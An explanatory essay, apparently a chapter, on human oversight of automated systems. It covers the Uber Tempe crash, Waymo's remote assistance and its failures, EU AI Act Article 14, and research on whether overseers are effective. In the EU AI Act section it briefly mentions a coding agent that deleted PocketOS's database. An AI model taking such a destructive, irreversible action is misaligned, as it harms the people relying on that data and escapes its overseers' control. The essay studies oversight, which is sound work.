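On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving the car, a modified Volvo, while an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

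| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
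| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people. Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

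Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if braking could prevent the collision, and by then it was too late for that.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to prevent the crash or reduce its force.

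Watching a show is more deliberate than the lapses of attention in laboratory experiments, but the operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. On the first loop that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road without consequence. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor.

### How long a person needs to take over

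The same trip gives a rough measure of how quickly the operator could respond to a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later.

At 44 mph, the car would travel about 60 metres in three seconds and then need a little over 20 metres to stop at full braking, or about 80 metres in total. It was 107 metres from the point of impact when its radar first detected the woman, so an alert at that moment would have left enough room. An alert 1.7 seconds later, at 74 metres, would have come slightly too late for a full stop, and the actual alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

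One person's response can't establish how long people generally need, but it shows why a warning is a weak safeguard here. The system has to detect a problem several seconds ahead, and this one was still misclassifying the woman. An operator already watching the road can react without a warning, but has to keep watching for hours. Attention can decline within half an hour when little happens, yet Uber required a break only after 4.5 hours of continuous driving.

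### Supervising the person who watches

Uber had installed cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. The company had reason to review them, because in the previous year it had caught 18 operators breaking its rules on phone use. It fired nine and retrained the others.

Uber had also removed other protections, which left safety almost entirely dependent on one person's attention. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in each car, and Uber dropped that role partly to test more cars. It also turned off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking turned on. The braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below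 10 mph in the other three.

After the crash, Uber brought back the second employee, turned Volvo's braking back on, and removed the one-second delay. It also installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor.

Such driver monitoring might have helped in Tempe, but mostly before the operator's final glance down. An alert three seconds into that glance would have left her about three seconds before impact. Seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, and the 26.5-second glance came more than 20 minutes before the crash. A supervisor who received those reports could have ended the drive. Monitoring is better at catching phone use than a wandering mind, because cameras can't tell whether someone who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

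Private cars with driver assistance use the same structure, usually with no employer to supervise the driver. In Level 2 automation, the car steers and adjusts its speed, but the driver must watch constantly. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation helped cause crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it urged six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers. Most replied with plans to do so.

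A product's name can encourage such overreliance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, accuses Tesla of misleading customers by calling a system that requires constant supervision "Full Self-Driving".

### How Waymo's remote assistance works

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars have Level 4 automation, which means they do all the driving within a set area and must stop safely by themselves if something fails.

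Waymo explains what its remote staff do in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). When a car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, it sends a request to a shared pool of staff. An available staff member with the right certification answers a question or suggests a path. The car checks a suggested path against what its sensors detect and can reject the suggestion. The staff member then returns to the pool.

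Remote staff usually respond within seconds, and in most cases the car resolves the problem before they answer. They don't watch any car continuously and can't steer or brake it. One tool lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training. A car that loses its connection is supposed to find a place to pull over by itself.

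| | Operator in the driver's seat (Uber, 2018) | Remote assistance (Waymo, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | One per car | About 70 on duty for 3,000 cars |
| Person's task | Watch constantly and take control | Answer when the car sends a request |
| Who must prevent a collision | The person, in many emergencies | The car |
| If nobody responds | The car may crash | The car may wait or pull over |

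Remote assistance demands much more of the car, which has to detect hazards, brake in time, recognise when it is unsure and find somewhere safe to stop. The remote agent doesn't have to stay alert through uneventful hours, because each request brings a specific question. The NTSB described a crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked by itself before hitting a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

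The arrangement also needs far fewer people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Some cars are out of service at any given time, so the working ratio is probably lower, but Waymo keeps the exact figure confidential. Its fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty.

All seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help, so the frequency is unknown. The US has no federal standards for remote assistance, and practice varies between companies. Tesla, for example, lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph.

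### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote staff can also make an automated car less safe by giving it a wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, as state law requires. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

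Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice from remote human agents. That protection should work when an agent suggests a path through something the car can detect, such as a cyclist. It is weaker when the car asks for help because it can't interpret what it detects, since it then has little basis for rejecting the answer. A second agent could check answers that would let a car proceed past a possible school bus, though the car would wait longer. Investigators have not yet determined why the agent answered incorrectly.

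### The safety record

Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million miles in five urban areas, through June 2026. It counts crashes with no human driver in the car, regardless of fault, and estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. By this method, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury.

Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply about three such crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. Chance may have affected so small a count, but Waymo's true rate is probably at least 85% below the human one (using a 95% confidence interval and treating the human estimate as exact). Fatal crashes are rarer, so there is less evidence about them.

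Independent research also found that the cars crash less than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so the 68% and 95% figures could both be right.

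Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the data come only from city roads that Waymo had already mapped. The data also reflect the cars and remote staff working together, so they can't show how safe the cars would be without help. Crash counts leave out the harm a car does by stopping in the wrong place.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller.

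In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests to remote staff rose well above their usual level, staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm.

Its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that day, in the category regulators use for cars that can't proceed without outside help. The company says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

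Stopping was safe for the passengers, but not for someone waiting for the ambulance. The cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but their high success rate at junctions did not prevent the disruption. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

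Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A city supervisor said the legal limit is 30 seconds.

### When every car needs help at once

A company can staff for average demand, plus a margin, as long as its cars need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote agents, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On an ordinary day, each car drives for two hours between requests. Three or four agents are busy on average, and only about one request in 400 has to wait.

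During a power cut, each of the 800 cars might reach a dark traffic signal and request confirmation after every five minutes of driving. Keeping up would take about 73 agents. Ten agents can answer 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 40 minutes and stands still for 35 of them.

| Situation | Agents | Driving time between requests | Time stopped per request | Cars stopped at any moment |
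|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10 | 2 hours | 30 seconds | 3 |
| Power cut | 10 | 5 minutes | 35 minutes | 700 |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 20 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 600 |
| Power cut, a tenth as many requests | 10 | 50 minutes | About 35 seconds | 9 |

Doubling the staff barely helps, while making requests rarer solves the problem. These numbers are hypothetical and harsher than the real event, in which many cars crossed dark traffic signals without a long wait. But some of the cars in the real event were also blocking one another, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law. This made the event worse, and the numbers don't account for it. Staff might have needed to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each request goes to whichever agent is available.

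Sharing remote staff between cities helps in a local emergency, because people who normally assist cars elsewhere can join in. It doesn't help if a faulty software update affects every city at once. A company whose AI agents escalate cases to a small team faces the same risk. For example, if a supplier changes a web form, thousands of copies of an agent could ask for help on the same morning.

### What Waymo changed

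Waymo mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. It also gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that it can respond sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo described better training for emergency hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA.

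With fewer confirmations, the cars make more decisions without a human check. This is a good trade if staff almost always confirmed what the car was going to do, but Waymo has not published how often they corrected it. The change also deals with only one known cause of cars blocking traffic. It doesn't help when a car's battery is flat, because remote advice can't move the car. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars idled in a holiday traffic jam in San Francisco until their batteries ran out, and they blocked traffic for hours.

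A more general remedy is to limit the number of cars to what the available staff can support. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Edward J. Markey's office in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer cars available. Pausing new trips early would have a similar effect, although cars already on the road would still need help. California's new rules also let local officials restrict driverless cars' access to an area during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

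Remote assistance does not help when a car makes a mistake without requesting it. In November 2026, Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars for a software fix because some had driven into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but within days three more cars entered lanes that road workers had closed with cones. California banned the company's cars from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

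A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't request help with it. An attentive person in the driver's seat would probably notice the cones. When the only staff are remote, the first to notice may be a passenger, a police officer or a road worker. Emergency crews can switch off the automated system and move a stopped car themselves, as they did with two cars during the power cut, but by then the car may already be in the closed lane.

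## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of certain AI systems, however reliable they are. By contrast, Anthropic and Waymo chose their own oversight structures, and Doctronic negotiated one with the state of Utah. No organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirement.

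### Which systems the duty covers, and when

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems used in areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, so the duty would normally cover an AI system that reads breast scans. A system in a listed area may be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, but its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) has to document its assessment of that risk.

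Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually be high-risk even if it were rarely wrong. A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database probably would not be high-risk, although it can do serious damage.

The amendment is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postpones the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), calls the postponement the amendment's most consequential change. Legislators said they postponed the duty because the technical standards for complying with the Act and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late. They did not change the wording of Article 14.

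High-risk systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a provider replaces the model inside an older agent, the exemption depends on whether the replacement counts as a significant design change.

### What overseers must be able to do

A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it. *Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority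 and support.

As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the provider must enable these people to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

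Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits they cannot override. It also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene".

The requirement on automation bias concerns overseers' awareness of it, and knowing about a bias may do little to prevent it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) consider this requirement out of place among mostly technical ones, because overseers are also subject to many other biases, and to exhaustion and low motivation.

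Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14 requires overseers to understand a system's output but doesn't mention its input. The input mattered in Utah, where a physician could find an agent's recommendation reasonable without knowing that the patient was pregnant.

### The two-person check

Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Under this form of human-in-the-loop oversight, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it.

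The second person adds more when the two make different mistakes. Untrained reviewers accepted 21% of the hardest false matches in the face recognition experiment. Two of them would both accept about 4% if their errors were independent, but 21% if the same false matches fooled them both. Working separately stops one reviewer from copying the other, but it doesn't stop them from making the same mistakes on their own.

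The check may also be missing where a false match can do great harm. EU or national lawmakers can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police in a country that used this exception could arrest someone after only one officer had looked at the match.

### Whether other decisions need approval

For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it doesn't require them to approve each decision. Its wording allows several oversight structures.

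| Structure | How it fits Article 14 |
|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Allowed, but compulsory only for remote biometric identification |
| Watching with power to interrupt | Fits the requirements to monitor and stop the system, if people have time to react |
| Escalation | Allowed, if people can also monitor and override decisions that the system does not pass on |
| After-the-fact audit | Plausible for decisions that people can reverse, but weak for irreversible ones |
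| Human command | Fits the built-in limits and the choice not to use a system, but is probably not enough without a way to override single decisions |

Courts have not yet tested this reading of the text. Sterz and colleagues explain that following the technical standards will create only a presumption of compliance. In a dispute, a court will still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

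The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can require more human involvement than Article 14 of the AI Act does. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank may therefore need a person to take part in loan decisions even where Article 14 would require that person only to monitor the system.

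High reliability can reduce the oversight that Article 14 requires, but it doesn't remove the duty. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so an agent that fails less often at the same task poses less risk. Oversight also particularly targets the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy.

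However, a reliable agent often gets more autonomy, which calls for more oversight. Sterz and colleagues also note that reliability makes automation bias more likely. The provider of a very reliable agent might therefore be able to justify fewer reviews but have to do more to keep the reviewers alert and informed.

Advice on AI agents is more specific than the AI Act about which actions need a person. The escalation rules in Reid and colleagues' 2026 report for the Australian government would have covered the PocketOS deletion, because they apply to any irreversible action in any industry. The report also recommends testing reviewers with planted failures, which Article 14 does not require. Unlike the Act, the report is not binding. The Act's 2026 amendment lists "Agentic AI" as an emerging technology in a set of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but this does not add to overseers'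 duties.

### Green's case against oversight rules

A duty of oversight could make things worse if the overseers can't do the job. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, including the draft AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful" precisely.

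Green argues that most evidence contradicts the assumption behind these policies. A restriction on "solely" automated decisions is easy to avoid, because an agency can add an employee who approves everything. Reviewers with real discretion are often bad at recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Training and instructions to verify its output don't eliminate automation bias, and explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. The judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

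Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green finds this reasoning contradictory, because there is no reason to use the tool if it may not change any sentence, and if it may, the court should have examined whether it was good enough. The court avoided that question by relying on the judge's discretion.

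Green would replace such rules with institutional review in two stages. An agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm is acceptable in principle, trustworthy, and suited to the decision. If the algorithm is to have human oversight, the agency would also have to show in experiments that people can oversee it, testing members of the public first and then the staff who would do the job. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get council approval before using surveillance technology.

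Green recommends leaving a decision mainly or wholly to an algorithm when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. He warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. He agrees with those who would loosen oversight of reliable systems, but he wants the evidence before deployment.

Much of Green's evidence concerns tools that advise judges and police, some of which had high error rates. He also uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision. His criticism therefore applies most strongly to approval and less to the power to limit a system or switch it off. He also cites contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Repeating public approval whenever a provider changed an agent's model would be slow.

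His demand for experiments is easier to combine with the AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways of showing that a system meets Article 14, completing a checklist and testing empirically whether the oversight works. A checklist is simpler, but according to the paper it may fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk. For example, a provider could tick a box for having a stop button without testing whether people press it in time.

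### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues accept that much oversight fails, but they argue against dismissing it before working out what would make it effective. On their account, an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Someone who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would prevent the harm | A developer watching a deletion that takes nine seconds |
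| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and how to prevent it | A physician who doesn't know that a patient is pregnant |
| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive, choose an action and carry it out | A safety driver whose mind wanders on an uneventful road |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risk | A manager whose targets conflict with fair hiring |

Sterz and colleagues consider a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control morally responsible for the outcome. In their account, effective oversight requires that this person also have fitting intentions. Article 14 covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well and self-control less directly, but it barely covers intentions.

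The conditions help explain why some remedies fall short. A stop button gives an overseer causal power but no knowledge of when to press it. Requiring reviewers to justify each override might make them more careful, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it could also discourage them from overriding when they suspect an error but can't yet explain it.

Sterz and colleagues derive the conditions from conceptual analysis and don't test them. They also don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough, which they expect to vary with the situation. For a very reliable agent, self-control may be the hardest condition to maintain, because the overseer has so little to do. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the conditions to the design of oversight jobs and recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and autonomy, which is difficult if the job consists of waiting for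 a failure.

### An experiment on discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment to test whether overseers prevent discrimination, one of the risks to fundamental rights that Article 14 is meant to reduce (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up sets of numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much of it to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models ignored both and were somewhat less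 accurate, at about 85% compared with 91–92%.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They earned more if the applicants they chose did well or repaid more. The researchers randomly varied whether the professionals had an AI's recommendations, and told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Recommendations | Professionals | Gender bias in choices | Nationality bias in choices |
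|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | Disappeared | Not reduced |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they did not follow either closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

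The overseers rejected much of the AI's advice, but discrimination remained, partly because they overrode the AI to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The overseers could reject a recommendation and knew about the AI's fault, but they may have lacked the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require.

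This is good evidence that a warning and an override button may not prevent discrimination. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because the generic AI's fault was present throughout and each person made only 12 choices for small sums. The applicants and tasks were also much simpler than those in real hiring or lending.

Discrimination is also hard to detect in a single decision. Choosing a German man over an Italian woman may be justified in one case, but the bias becomes visible only across many cases. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes regularly, which an organisation could do through audits and human command. In its summary of the study, the European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

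### Reasons for a responsible person that do not depend on error rates

Suppose a bank's agent decides loan applications and gets only one in 10,000 wrong. An applicant it rejects may still want to know why and want a person to reconsider. Even if the agent made no errors, its accuracy would not settle who should be accountable for its decisions.

Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition of accountability as "an obligation to explain and to justify" one's conduct. The agent can produce an explanation, but the bank can't discipline it and a court can't order it to pay compensation. So a person or organisation has to answer for the decision to use the agent and for what it does.

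An explanation also lets the applicant check the facts. If the bank refused the loan because of a debt the applicant has already repaid, the applicant needs to know the reason to correct the error. The GDPR allows people to contest certain automated decisions and ask for a person to intervene. Green considers this right a weak safeguard, because people have to know about it and use it after the harm has occurred, and a remedy may take a long time. The bank should therefore not treat few complaints as proof that its agent rarely makes mistakes.

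Some decisions have no agreed right answer, so their error rate can't be calculated. For example, a welfare officer may have to decide whether unusual family circumstances justify an exception. Green argues that decisions like this need human discretion because they involve applying conflicting goals to an individual case. A system could very accurately predict what officers usually decide and still be unsuitable for deciding when to make an exception.

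For most loan applications, these reasons require someone who can see the records, explain the decision and reverse it, but they don't require a person to approve every decision. If the agent is very reliable, that person might have time to examine each disputed case properly. Reviewing decisions afterwards works for a refused loan, which the bank can still grant later, but not for an action that nobody can undo.

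### When the overseer takes the blame

Naming a responsible person can also protect those who had more control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

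Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false face recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Green agrees that they could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use the system.

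People in such a position may not feel responsible either. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. An organisation that appoints an overseer without giving them a real choice may therefore not get better decisions or an overseer who feels accountable for them.

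Elish's objection is a reason to match responsibility to control, and Sterz and colleagues' conditions offer a way to do this. A reviewer who has the time, information and authority to stop a harmful action shares responsibility for letting it through. If a company asks that reviewer to approve hundreds of actions a day, and the reviewer misses a failure because of approval fatigue, most of the responsibility belongs to the managers who set the workload. In Sterz and colleagues' account, an overseer and a deployer can both be responsible for the same risk, so blaming the reviewer does not necessarily clear the company.
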